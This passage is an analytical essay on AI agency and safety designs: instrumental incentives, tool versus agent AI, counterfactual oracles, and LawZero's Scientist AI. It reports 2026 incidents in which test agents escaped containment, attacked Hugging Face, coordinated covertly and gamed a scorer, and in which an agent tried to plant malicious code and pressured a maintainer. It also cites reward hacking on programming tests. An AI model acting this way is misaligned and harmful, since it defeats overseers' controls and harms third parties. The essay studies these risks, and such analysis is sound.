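Limiting how long a goal lasts may weaken the argument. When only the next state counts, the tendency that Turner and colleagues describe disappears in their main example. It also disappears for the courier. The courier would compare being off with being in the corridor, and randomly chosen rewards are equally likely to favour either.

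Suppose each delivery takes 10 steps and the caretaker will switch the robot off after 100. Locking him out takes 5 steps and gives the robot another 1,000. If its goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible, it can deliver 109 by locking him out, but only 10 otherwise. If its goal is just to deliver the current parcel quickly, locking him out delays that delivery by 5 steps and has no benefit.

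However, the second robot would still have a reason to lock the caretaker out if he were about to switch it off mid-delivery. A small goal can also justify a lot of effort when it is very hard to achieve. If the parcel's destination is behind a locked door, the robot may benefit from getting into the office where the caretaker keeps the keys. A designer who wants to limit what a system does therefore has to limit its time and means as well as its goal.

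### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that the ability to carry out long tasks goes together with something like wanting, in a behavioural sense that doesn't involve feelings. Long tasks run into unforeseen obstacles, so a system that reliably completes them has to keep finding new ways to reach the same result. Soares thought it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, if AI became good at such tasks without also wanting things more in this sense.

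*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that developers can't make a system docile just by wanting it to be, because training rewards whatever works, including cheating that goes unnoticed. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the general problem. This is good evidence that training can reward the wrong thing, but cheating on a short test tells us little about how a system would behave on long tasks.

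One critic replied that a model could write a novel with foreshadowing, which requires planning over hundreds of pages, without pursuing any goal across situations. He gave a 70% chance that AI would write novels as good as typical published ones by December 2025. If it did, he was 85% confident that a model as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. He expected most agency to come from scaffolds that prompt a model to plan, criticise and try again. Others objected that the bet couldn't settle anything without a way to measure whether a model was tool-like.

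The two sides disagree partly because a system can be persistent in two ways. It can keep pursuing its current goal despite obstacles, and it can keep the same goal over time. The courier's planner keeps looking for a route to room 14 however many doors are closed, but if somebody changes the stored destination to room 9, it will look just as persistently for a route there. Soares's argument gives a good reason to expect persistence within a delivery, but much less reason to expect the goal to stay the same across deliveries. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives no reason to expect a stable goal either, because their experimenter provides every goal.

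Persistence within a single task may still be enough to cause harm, because a system can find many uses for extra access and resources during a long or difficult task.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability, but meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI says that agents got around these controls and broke into its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI had not intended to release accounted for most of the activity.

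Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, investigated independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a separate incident later that month. It had run agents through a security challenge on a simulated network 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of these runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities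 to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

### Lasting goals, the score or poor containment

The July agents seem to have been trying mainly to pass their tests. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mostly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. They relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse the records and could not check all of that work, so their account of the July agents' motives is uncertain. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

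The agents had worked out answers that the scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly believed that it would also check how they had got them. Much of what they did was meant to pass that nonexistent check rather than to earn the real score.

Their behaviour only partly fits the third step of the argument. Many agents sought credentials and shared infrastructure that could be useful for almost anything, as the argument predicts. But some risked or ended their own runs to get information for others, which one would not expect if their priority was to stay in operation. Some of these agents thought they had already failed, so continuing may have been little use to them. OpenAI also trains its models to work together in certain settings, and believes this carried over to agents that were supposed to be working separately.

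There is evidence that the agents had a lasting tendency to cheat and probe beyond the permitted limits, but none of this shows that they shared a lasting goal. OpenAI found that both behaviors had become more common during training, where they sometimes earned a reward. The models could carry this tendency from one task to another without pursuing the same outcome each time. The tendency also depended heavily on the situation. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the software and instructions the company uses in its products could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less common.

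The incident also weakens Thorstad's reply about moral understanding, because it shows that a model can know which actions are unacceptable and take them anyway. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them.

Poor containment explains how the July agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they tried to. In AISI's tests, no agent escaped from its test environment, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access. OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use it. A mistake in their instructions also led some to believe that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. But AISI says that this doesn't fully explain their behaviour, since in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed. It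 is also unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real.

Without tools, the same models could have described either attack, but somebody else would have had to carry it out. Removing tools would not remove every danger, because the agent in AISI's most serious case was also trying to persuade a person, which a model can do with text alone. It also would not undo what a model had learned in training, so the same tendency could reappear if somebody later connected the model to new tools. This is one reason some proposals, including the Scientist AI, would change how a system is trained as well as what it can do.

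## Tools, oracles and services, and the argument that agents outperform them

The simplest response to these dangers is to have a machine work out what to do and let people do it. Researchers have proposed several versions of this idea. Critics reply that planning is already the dangerous part, or that agents will outcompete systems restricted in this way.

### Google Maps as a model for AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. Users who dislike the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking them would serve.

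Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool displays A along with its likely results and some alternatives. He believed that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and he expected the same of very advanced AI.

An engineer could turn the courier's planner into a tool by disconnecting the motors and showing the route to a human porter. The planner itself would not change, so its classification would stay much the same under most accounts of inner organisation. Karnofsky's distinction depends instead on whether the system's output is carried out automatically or shown to a person.

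Karnofsky also answered some objections. A tool that needed more data could display a suggestion for collecting it, and designers could remove the human check once a particular kind of collection had proved safe. If people used a tool to design better versions of itself, the process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. Some people might build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky thought they would ignore advice about giving agents safe goals, and that the way to stop them was through security measures.

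Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, arguing that a tool and an agent would differ much less in how they work internally than in how they behave, and that making either one safe would take almost the same skills. Even Google Maps can't check every possible route, so its answer depends partly on the shortcuts it uses to search. Harder problems need much more than shortcuts. Computer scientists took about 30 years to produce a program that solves any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A tool that improved on such work would have to do original research and write its own programs.

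It is also hard to display a result in a form that people can check. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only by producing a tree of billions of positions. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might not be able to confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. Designers could require plans that users understand, but the system would then have to predict how people will react to different explanations and choose between them. Yudkowsky illustrates the risk with an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system tells him that he will certainly die soon. This leads him to kill himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

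One answer is to keep the two calculations separate. The courier tool can choose a route by its length and print it in a fixed format, so that it never picks words for their effect on the porter. This works for a route of eight moves, but not for Deep Blue's tree, which would be unreadable in any fixed format.

A later dialogue, *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, argues that the danger comes from the search for a plan, whoever carries the plan out. Most plans that would probably cure cancer, for example, involve gaining resources, and most ways of gaining resources conflict with what people value. A researcher who asks for 100 plans and expects half to be reasonable may find that none are. If the courier tool's options included locking doors, and its owner asked how to deliver the most parcels, it would display the plan that locks the caretaker out. The porter would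 presumably cross out that step, but he might miss it in a plan with 10,000 steps.

One commenter pointed out that the same argument could be made about winning at chess, where it clearly fails. They hoped that the first systems able to do important research would be much worse at taking over the world than at science, because evolution shaped humans to be agents far more than to think abstractly. Another suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the outside world, which seems a better guide than counting plans. A program that proves theorems can search enormous numbers of proofs without considering anything that affects people, but a program that plans a new company has to consider such things.

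### Oracles in boxes

An oracle answers questions and has no other way to act. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Karnofsky objected that this literature treated an oracle as an agent trapped in a box, whereas the tools he had in mind had no motivation to escape. His objection is fair, but it is sensible to design a box on the assumption that the system inside will try to escape.

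One problem is that an oracle's prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose that if an oracle predicts a bank's failure, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time, but if it predicts survival, the bank survives 90% of the time. An oracle that maximises its chance of being right will predict failure.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle" to avoid this. It works as follows:

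1. The oracle gives an answer, o, about some quantity, F, such as a company's profit.
2. Usually, the system switches the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
3. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. They call this an erasure, E. An automatic scorer waits to see what F turns out to be and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is therefore

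R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the highest expected score by giving the expected value of F. One example is −(F − o)². Only erased answers earn anything, so the best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers or persuading them to open the box earns nothing, because the oracle gets no reward when there are readers.

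They tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When a prediction was erased before anyone saw it, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of this figure plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle predicted 6, it made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for erased predictions but not for published ones. An oracle rewarded for accurate published predictions would instead have learned to predict 10.5, because publishing that prediction would make the profit 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

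An answer about a world in which nobody reads it can be very useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that they can prove wrong by acting on them. The design is less useful for other questions, such as whether a medical treatment will work, because somebody has to test the treatment after an erasure or there will be no result to score the answer against. The design can also fail if people put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might account for this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

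Erasures also slow down training. If the system erases one answer in 100, producing 1,000 training examples takes about 100,000 questions. The 2021 paper describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the oracle uses for planning, so people can read every answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows why the incentive disappears. In its diagram of the counterfactual oracle, no path leads from the actual state of the world to the reward. But the diagram doesn't show that a trained network will optimize only for that reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scorer, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to find out how a scorer worked.

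Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. It might answer yes or no, or name one company from a list and be rewarded according to how well that company's shares do. People always read these answers, so an answer can still be self-fulfilling. The oracle must also optimize only the reward for its next answer, because several harmless answers can add up to a harmful message. The courier's moves, for example, are only 2 bits each, but after 1,000 moves it could be anywhere in the building. Using two oracles doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. Suppose designers trust messages of up to 5 bits but need one of 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They can safely ask two oracles for half each only if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

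Both oracles are agents that choose their answers to maximise reward. Their safety comes from the reward or from the list of answers they can choose from. A pure predictor would not choose its answers to maximise reward.

### Services and divided agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) imagines very advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which does a limited job. Developing new services would be one of these jobs. Together the services could do anything a general agent could, but no single service would need goals beyond its own task. Drexler objects to the usual picture of very advanced AI as the mind of a single rational agent, which underlies most of this debate and comes from idealised models of human decision makers.

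A courier company could use one service to keep track of the doors, another to plan routes and a third to drive the motors. Engineers would judge the route service only on its routes, so locking out the caretaker would not help it. One objection is that the three services together are a courier robot. The company as a whole would pass a behavioural test for agency, and it might gain resources even if none of its parts was trying to.

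Drexler's work helped to inspire a more general proposal, which divides an agent into four parts: goals, knowledge of the situation, the ability to plan, and the ability to carry plans out. In a person these are hard to separate, but people often get some of them from somebody else. A client can ask a coach for a plan, and an executor carries out the wishes of someone who has died. The courier's owner could divide the work in several ways:

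| Arrangement | What the owner provides | What the machine provides |
|---|---|---|
| Planning adviser | Goal, a description of the doors, the porter | Route |
| Planning oracle | Goal, the porter | Knowledge of the doors, route |
| Agentic tool | Goal, choice of which job to do | Local knowledge, detailed route, delivery |
| Autonomous agent | Goal | Everything else |

The proposal's main attraction is that a planner could be very good at serving other people's goals without having any of its own. Similarly, a homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to burgle the house. But it may be hard to train a powerful general planner without also training some aim into it, which would distort its plans.

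The July attack suggests that this is a real problem, since training had given the agents a tendency to cheat that appeared nowhere in their instructions. An engineer can read and change a goal kept in a separate file, but the planner may still have goals that aren't in the file. Someone could also undo the separation by connecting an oracle to a machine that carries out its answers.

### Why agents might win

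The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such restrictions won't last, because agents will be more useful and more intelligent than tools.

The argument about usefulness relies on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision of a trading program, improving the program can at most double the speed of each decision. Suppose the courier robot takes 4 seconds to make a move and a clerk takes 6 seconds to approve it. Making the robot infinitely fast would cut the time per move from 10 seconds to 6, but removing the clerk would cut it to 4 with no change to the robot.

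The delay from human approval depends on how often the system needs it. For a route of eight moves, approving every move brings the total to 80 seconds. Approving the whole route once brings it to 38, only 6 more than with no approval. Most software acts without any approval. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that computers reallocate memory without the user's permission and cars adjust their fuel mixture without the driver's.

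People can also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which human players work with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, they mostly chose between moves the programs suggested. From around 2007, the humans were no longer a useful check on the programs, and human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games.

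For his second, less obvious claim, Gwern argues that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can do anything a tool can by choosing not to act. He calls this a trivial proof, though he notes that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting isn't helpful. That requirement is a serious limitation, because the proof compares the best possible systems, and training may not find them. In the ReAct experiments, the same model answered slightly fewer HotpotQA questions correctly when it could search Wikipedia than when it only reasoned.

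The argument also holds that agents can learn from fewer examples because they can choose which ones to collect. Suppose the courier has to find the minimum battery charge for crossing the building, to within 1 percentage point. It would need about 100 records of trips made at random levels of charge, but only seven trials if it could choose the charge for each, starting at 50% and halving the remaining range each time. Gwern cites a similar theoretical result, in which the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε).

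Some skills are almost impossible to learn from records of past actions. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick anything up, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. An arm that can repeat its best movement so far and vary it will improve. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a system that only imitates records of experts never sees how to recover from those mistakes. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, but it became superhuman by playing against itself.

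Chai and Railton similarly call action a primary way of learning. An agent acts on its expectations, so every action also tests them. They cite AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned chess and Go without any human games. Its developers found that it played better as they removed human input. Chai and Railton also give a practical reason for autonomy. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't specify every turn in advance, and the car can't stop to consult anyone when it has to avoid a crash.

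Gwern supports his case with a long list of choices that neural networks can make to improve their performance, such as which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and even how to design other networks. Most of these choices have little to do with the kind of agency that worries people. A network that gives more weight to some words than others when translating a sentence isn't trying to change anything outside itself. The list shows that letting a system direct its own computation helps, but not that the system needs freedom to act in the world. Many of the advantages would also remain under Karnofsky's restrictions. For example, the courier tool could propose its seven battery trials and let the porter run them.

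The AlphaZero example is also weaker than it looks, because a system that acts during training doesn't have to act afterward. AlphaZero can lose millions of games against itself without harming anyone, whereas a company that learned by acting in the real world would harm itself or other people with its mistakes. Once AlphaZero is trained, its owner can use it as a tool that suggests moves to a human player. But such a tool is not a pure predictor, since training selected its moves for what they achieve.

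### A tool that recommends its own release

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong also worries that if someone asks a tool for the best way to achieve almost any goal with the resources available, the answer may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The tool is itself one of those resources, and it may be more capable than anything else its owner has. The plan might not propose this openly. It might be a complicated plan that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or it might lead people to follow the tool's advice so often that the tool is in charge in practice.

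One commenter objected that a system told to do one task and then stop would not create an agent that keeps pursuing the task. A good reply from Armstrong's side was that a tool that suggests a plan and then stops has obeyed the instruction, even if the plan is to turn the tool into an agent.

The title is misleading, though, because the tool doesn't need to want anything. If the clerk is the slowest part of the delivery process, "connect the planner to the motors" is correct advice. A designer could leave the system itself off the list of resources, which would prevent the open version of the plan but perhaps not the disguised one. By 2022, developers were already connecting language models to tools without such advice, because it was useful.

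### Prediction first, then practice

By 2023 the evidence seemed to favour tools. One critic of Gwern replied that tools and agents specialise in different things instead of competing. The critic argued that training a large model to predict fixed data is the best way to turn computing power into intelligence, and that agents are a light addition to such models. The critic estimated that 99.9% of the computation for GPT-3.5 went into its basic predictor. A system that had never chosen an experiment could write code, summarise articles and pass exams, which also counts against Gwern's strongest claims.

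The critic's figure is out of date. Since OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, in 2024, leading developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning, increasingly on tasks that involve using tools. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of capabilities rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The timing fits Gwern's argument, but it is weak evidence because developers changed many other things too.

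The order of training has lasted, with prediction first and reinforcement learning afterwards. Gwern himself calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. A model that had never seen a program would almost never write a working one by chance, so there would be little to reward. Training on prediction first solves the robot arm's problem by making early successes likely enough for reinforcement learning to improve on them.

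Agents have become more capable. METR measures how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so we can't tell from this result how much longer a task the model could complete.

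Businesses are adopting agents quickly, but the gains so far have been limited. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit. Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, reported by MIT Sloan in September, found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

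Amdahl's law is one explanation for that gap. If coding was originally about 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before would raise releases by 30%. The remaining work includes deciding what to build and checking it, which people still mostly do. A company could respond by automating those steps too, as Gwern would expect. But if the extra code is of little value, automating the checks would only release more of it.

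People also remain involved in long tasks, even when agents don't ask for approval at every step. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

These figures show that agents are improving and that companies want them, which supports Gwern's prediction about what people will build. They provide much less evidence about how much a company would lose by having a person approve each plan, because none of them compares an agent with the same model used as a tool for the same job.

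### What people will build and what they should build

Even if Gwern is right that agents will win in the market, it doesn't follow that people should prefer them. Suppose an unattended courier saves its owner £10 a day but causes £50,000 of damage to somebody else once every 1,000 days. The expected damage is £50 a day, so people as a whole would be better off with the clerk. The owner will still remove the clerk unless the law makes him pay for the damage, and a competitor who keeps a clerk will have higher costs.

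Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the spread of agents, though he thinks the pressure to use them will always exist. Karnofsky's answer about the race for power also applies here. If competition pushes people towards dangerous agents, that is a reason for rules that apply to every competitor, since one careful developer can't remove the pressure, and it isn't evidence that the agents are safe.

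Using a tool rather than an agent also slows some jobs much more than others. A high-frequency trading program would be useless if it had to wait for a person. But one of Gwern's own examples of a tool is a system that predicts which chemicals will work as drugs and leaves doctors to run the trials. If experts spend a week checking the suggestion before a year-long trial, skipping the check would save less than 2% of the total time.

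## Systems that only predict

An oracle that is rewarded for each answer still selects its answers for the reward they produce. Some researchers want to remove this selection by building a system that only estimates how likely things are and has no preference about what people do with its estimates. Such a predictor could contain detailed knowledge of people's goals without having any goals of its own. Keeping it free of goals is harder when its predictions affect the world, and when it learns from text written by people pursuing goals.

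### Predicting an agent

One of the courier robot's four designs is a network trained on records of human couriers. To predict what a courier bound for room 14 would do at a closed door, the network has to represent where the courier is going, but its training did not favour delivering the parcel.

But once an engineer connects the network's most likely predicted move to the motors, the robot delivers parcels, and most behavioural tests would classify it as an agent, even though the network hasn't changed. So when a developer says that a system "only predicts", that may be true of only one of its components.

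The pseudonymous writer janus popularized a similar distinction in *Simulators* (2022), an essay on language models trained only to predict text. It compares such a model to the laws of physics, and the characters in the model's text to events that happen under those laws. The same model can write a schemer's lines in one document and a saint's in the next, so it makes little sense to attribute either character's goals to the model. This seems right about a purely predictive model, but it does not rule out harm, because a simulated schemer with access to an email account can send real emails.

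In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and others considered getting useful work out of a predictor by choosing the text it has to continue, such as the opening of a future paper that solves some problem. One danger is that the predictor may infer that an AI wrote the paper, and then predict what that AI would write, including anything harmful.

The better the work a user asks for, the more likely an accurate predictor is to imitate an AI whose goals nobody has checked. Suppose AIs write 1% of the papers on a topic, and one AI paper in 100 contains a correct solution, compared with one human paper in 100,000. The odds that a correct solution came from an AI are then about 10 to 1. Users can choose conditions that make a human author more likely, but this limits how far beyond human work they can safely go.

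### Acting to make a prediction true

In neuroscience, the theory of active inference holds that brains use the same mechanism to predict and to act. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of people and AIs, explains it in episode 32 of Daniel Filan's podcast. On this theory, a brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs and tries to reduce the error. If a woman expects to be holding a cup of tea and isn't, she can remove the error by changing her expectation or by picking up the cup. Kulveit considers it fairly uncontroversial that brains predict their inputs, but more controversial that the same equations guide action.

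Reducing prediction errors doesn't by itself lead to anything useful, since a system could do it by making its surroundings more predictable. The theory therefore adds "fixed priors", which are predictions that experience cannot revise and that are, in effect, goals. For example, a person whose brain keeps predicting a normal body temperature can't get used to being cold, so they put on a sweater.

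Filan objected that a false belief should change, while an unsatisfied desire is a reason to change the world. Kulveit replied that a brain can infer the most likely position of the muscles, given that the hand will soon hold a cup, and then fill in the details of the movement. This explains how a prediction could control a hand, but something still has to determine which predictions the brain revises to fit the evidence and which ones the body acts to make true. In an artificial predictor, that depends on the training.

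*Predictive Minds*, a paper by Kulveit and others, applies the theory to language models. During pretraining, a model receives text that it cannot change, so it can reduce its errors only by revising its predictions. After release, its outputs change the world because people post them or act on them, but the results come back into training slowly, if at all. The paper considers what would happen if this loop got faster. Reinforcement learning on tasks that involve tools is one way to speed it up.

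### A forecast that makes itself true

Suppose that each morning a system publishes the probability that a bakery will sell out by noon. If the forecast is above one half, customers come early and the bakery sells out with probability 0.99. Otherwise, it sells out with probability 0.3. Forecasts of 0.99 and 0.3 would then both be accurate.

A common way to score a forecast q is log loss, which is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The expected losses of the two accurate forecasts are

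−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.06

−0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ 0.61.

The first expected loss is much lower because the result is nearly certain. If engineers score the system on what happens after it publishes its forecast, it scores better by announcing 0.99, and the bakery's shelves will be empty almost every day. Even a forecast of 0.6, which would be badly wrong, has an expected loss of only 0.51. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, but it rewards honest forecasts only if the forecast doesn't affect the event.

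Whether training favors forecasts that influence the outcome depends on how the engineers use the results. If they train on a fixed set of old records, no output can change what happened, so a system scores best by giving its best estimate. They might instead add each week's results to the records and train again. If a system started by forecasting a 0.3 chance that the bakery sells out, the bakery would sell out on 30% of days and the forecast would stay at 0.3. If it started at 0.6, the bakery would sell out on 99% of days and retraining would move the forecast up to 0.99. Retraining would never move the first system to 0.99 just because the loss is lower there. But if the engineers tried ten versions for a week each and kept the one with the smallest error, they would be selecting for 0.99, even though they had not trained any version to influence anyone.

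### Three pillars of agency

The Scientist AI is a detailed proposal for a predictor that avoids this kind of selection. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal, is developing it. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe agency as resting on three pillars, each of which comes in degrees:

- Affordances are the actions available to a system. A scale can only display a weight, but a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
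- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to them.
- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge efficiently and to reason with it.

According to "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks", a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on intelligence, affordances (the ways it can act on the world) and goal-directedness, and the risk should fall substantially if any one of these is missing. The paper proposes a Scientist AI, which is meant to have a great deal of intelligence, few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

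Their definition of a preference is unusually broad. It implies that a classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no preference, but one trained with double weight on a particular class does. Neither would have a goal by Butlin's criterion. The broad definition is sensible for a designer who wants to rule out even a slight bias, but it also means that a great deal of ordinary software has preferences.

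### Separating claims from facts

Language models can pick up goals from the people they imitate, and from later training that rewards answers people like. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address the goals learned by imitation by changing the training data. Before training, a step they call contextualisation turns every source into true statements. Measurements, proven theorems and program outputs can be stated as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a claim that a particular source made at a particular time.

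In the courier's building, a door sensor's reading could go into the dataset as "the north door was open at 8:05". If the caretaker wrote this in his log, the dataset would contain only "the caretaker wrote at 8:05 that the north door was open", which is true even if he was wrong. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that if the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would learn to repeat them, whereas a model trained on a contextualised dataset would only learn more about the people who make those claims.

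The predictor, Q, takes a context x and a statement y and returns a probability, Q(y | x). Users can therefore ask how likely the caretaker is to write that the door is open, or how likely it is that the door is actually open. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, describes the aim as asking what is probably true instead of what a human would say next.

Outside science, most of the records would be claims, so the predictor might get little training in judging facts. A second component, the Explainer, is meant to solve this by proposing unobserved statements, called latent variables, that could explain a record. When the record reports a claim, one of these variables must be whether the claim is true. The system then has to estimate whether the door was open in order to explain what the caretaker wrote.

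Suppose the door is open half the time. The caretaker writes "open" in the log 95% of the time when it is open, but 20% of the time when it is shut, because he sometimes copies yesterday's entry. An entry of "open" raises the probability that the door is open from 0.5 to 0.83. If a porter who is right 90% of the time then reports that the door is shut, the probability falls to 0.35. A system trained only to imitate the log would predict what the caretaker writes, which is usually "open".

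The same statements can help with harder questions. If a parcel arrives on time in 95% of cases when the door is open and 10% when it is shut, then based on the caretaker's note alone, the parcel has about an 80% chance of arriving on time. The system can return the statement about the door along with the answer, so a user can see what the estimate depends on.

Bengio and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the predictor will learn to rely on facts in this way. Their reason is that facts compress the data. One fact about the door helps to explain the log, the porter's report and the sensor reading, which a system without that fact would have to explain separately. But a statement could come to stand for something else inside the network. In a recorded talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) named this drift in meaning when asked which part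 of the project might prove hardest. He had arguments that it would not happen but could not rule it out, and he suggested checking the predictor's use of words against that of an ordinary language model.

### Training that ignores consequences

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior,

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where P_0 is a prior that favours simpler explanations and D_n is the fixed dataset of n records. This is what a perfect reasoner would believe after seeing the records and nothing else. The training objective, J(Q), measures how far the predictor is from the posterior and is zero only if the two agree on every question.

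Bengio and colleagues require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that no signal may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the effects of its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out choosing between versions by their errors after release, as the bakery's engineers did. Developers may still include the results of published forecasts as ordinary records in a later dataset for a new training run.

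This constrains the developers as well as their code. If a company kept paying for whichever predictor made its customers the most money, it would be selecting predictors for their consequences, even if J referred only to old records.

The predictor still has to be able to forecast the effects of its own forecasts, or it would be wrong about the bakery. It does this by answering hypothetical questions of the form "how likely is y if the system announces q?" For the bakery, the answer is 0.3 for every q up to one half and 0.99 for every q above it. A scaffold then looks for a forecast that agrees with its own effects:

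q = Q(y | x, do(forecast = q)).

Here "do" means that the forecast is set from outside, so the predictor can't infer anything about the past from it. The scaffold finds two solutions, 0.3 and 0.99, and must choose between them by a rule that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the forecast that is least certain about the future, which here would be 0.3, whereas log loss favours 0.99. Bengio and colleagues would also allow the scaffold to pick the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm.

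Sometimes no forecast is consistent with its own effects. If the bakery baked extra loaves whenever the forecast was above one half, its probability of selling out might be 0.2 after those forecasts and 0.8 after all others. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 0.3, and the scaffold could only choose the least inconsistent one, near one half. The method also relies on accurate answers to the hypothetical questions, and Fornasiere and colleagues call getting them an open problem.

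Consequence-invariance also has a mathematical version. Roughly, swapping two futures that were equally likely beforehand should not change the training. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a counter that moves one step left or right each time. Any forecast that gives "right" a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 makes itself true, so a predictor could steer the counter with its forecasts. But if a predictor that treats left and right symmetrically pushes right at 3, it has to push left at −3, so it can't steer the counter towards 5 from both positions.

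The predictor could still steer the counter towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has and whether the system's language can express them, but the paper does not analyse this. The invariance requirement also applies only to the training, so a predictor that has not yet reached the posterior may still lean one way by accident.

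### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the predictor how likely a specified harm, H, would be if it released the answer and if it withheld it. It compares the two using log-odds, logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if

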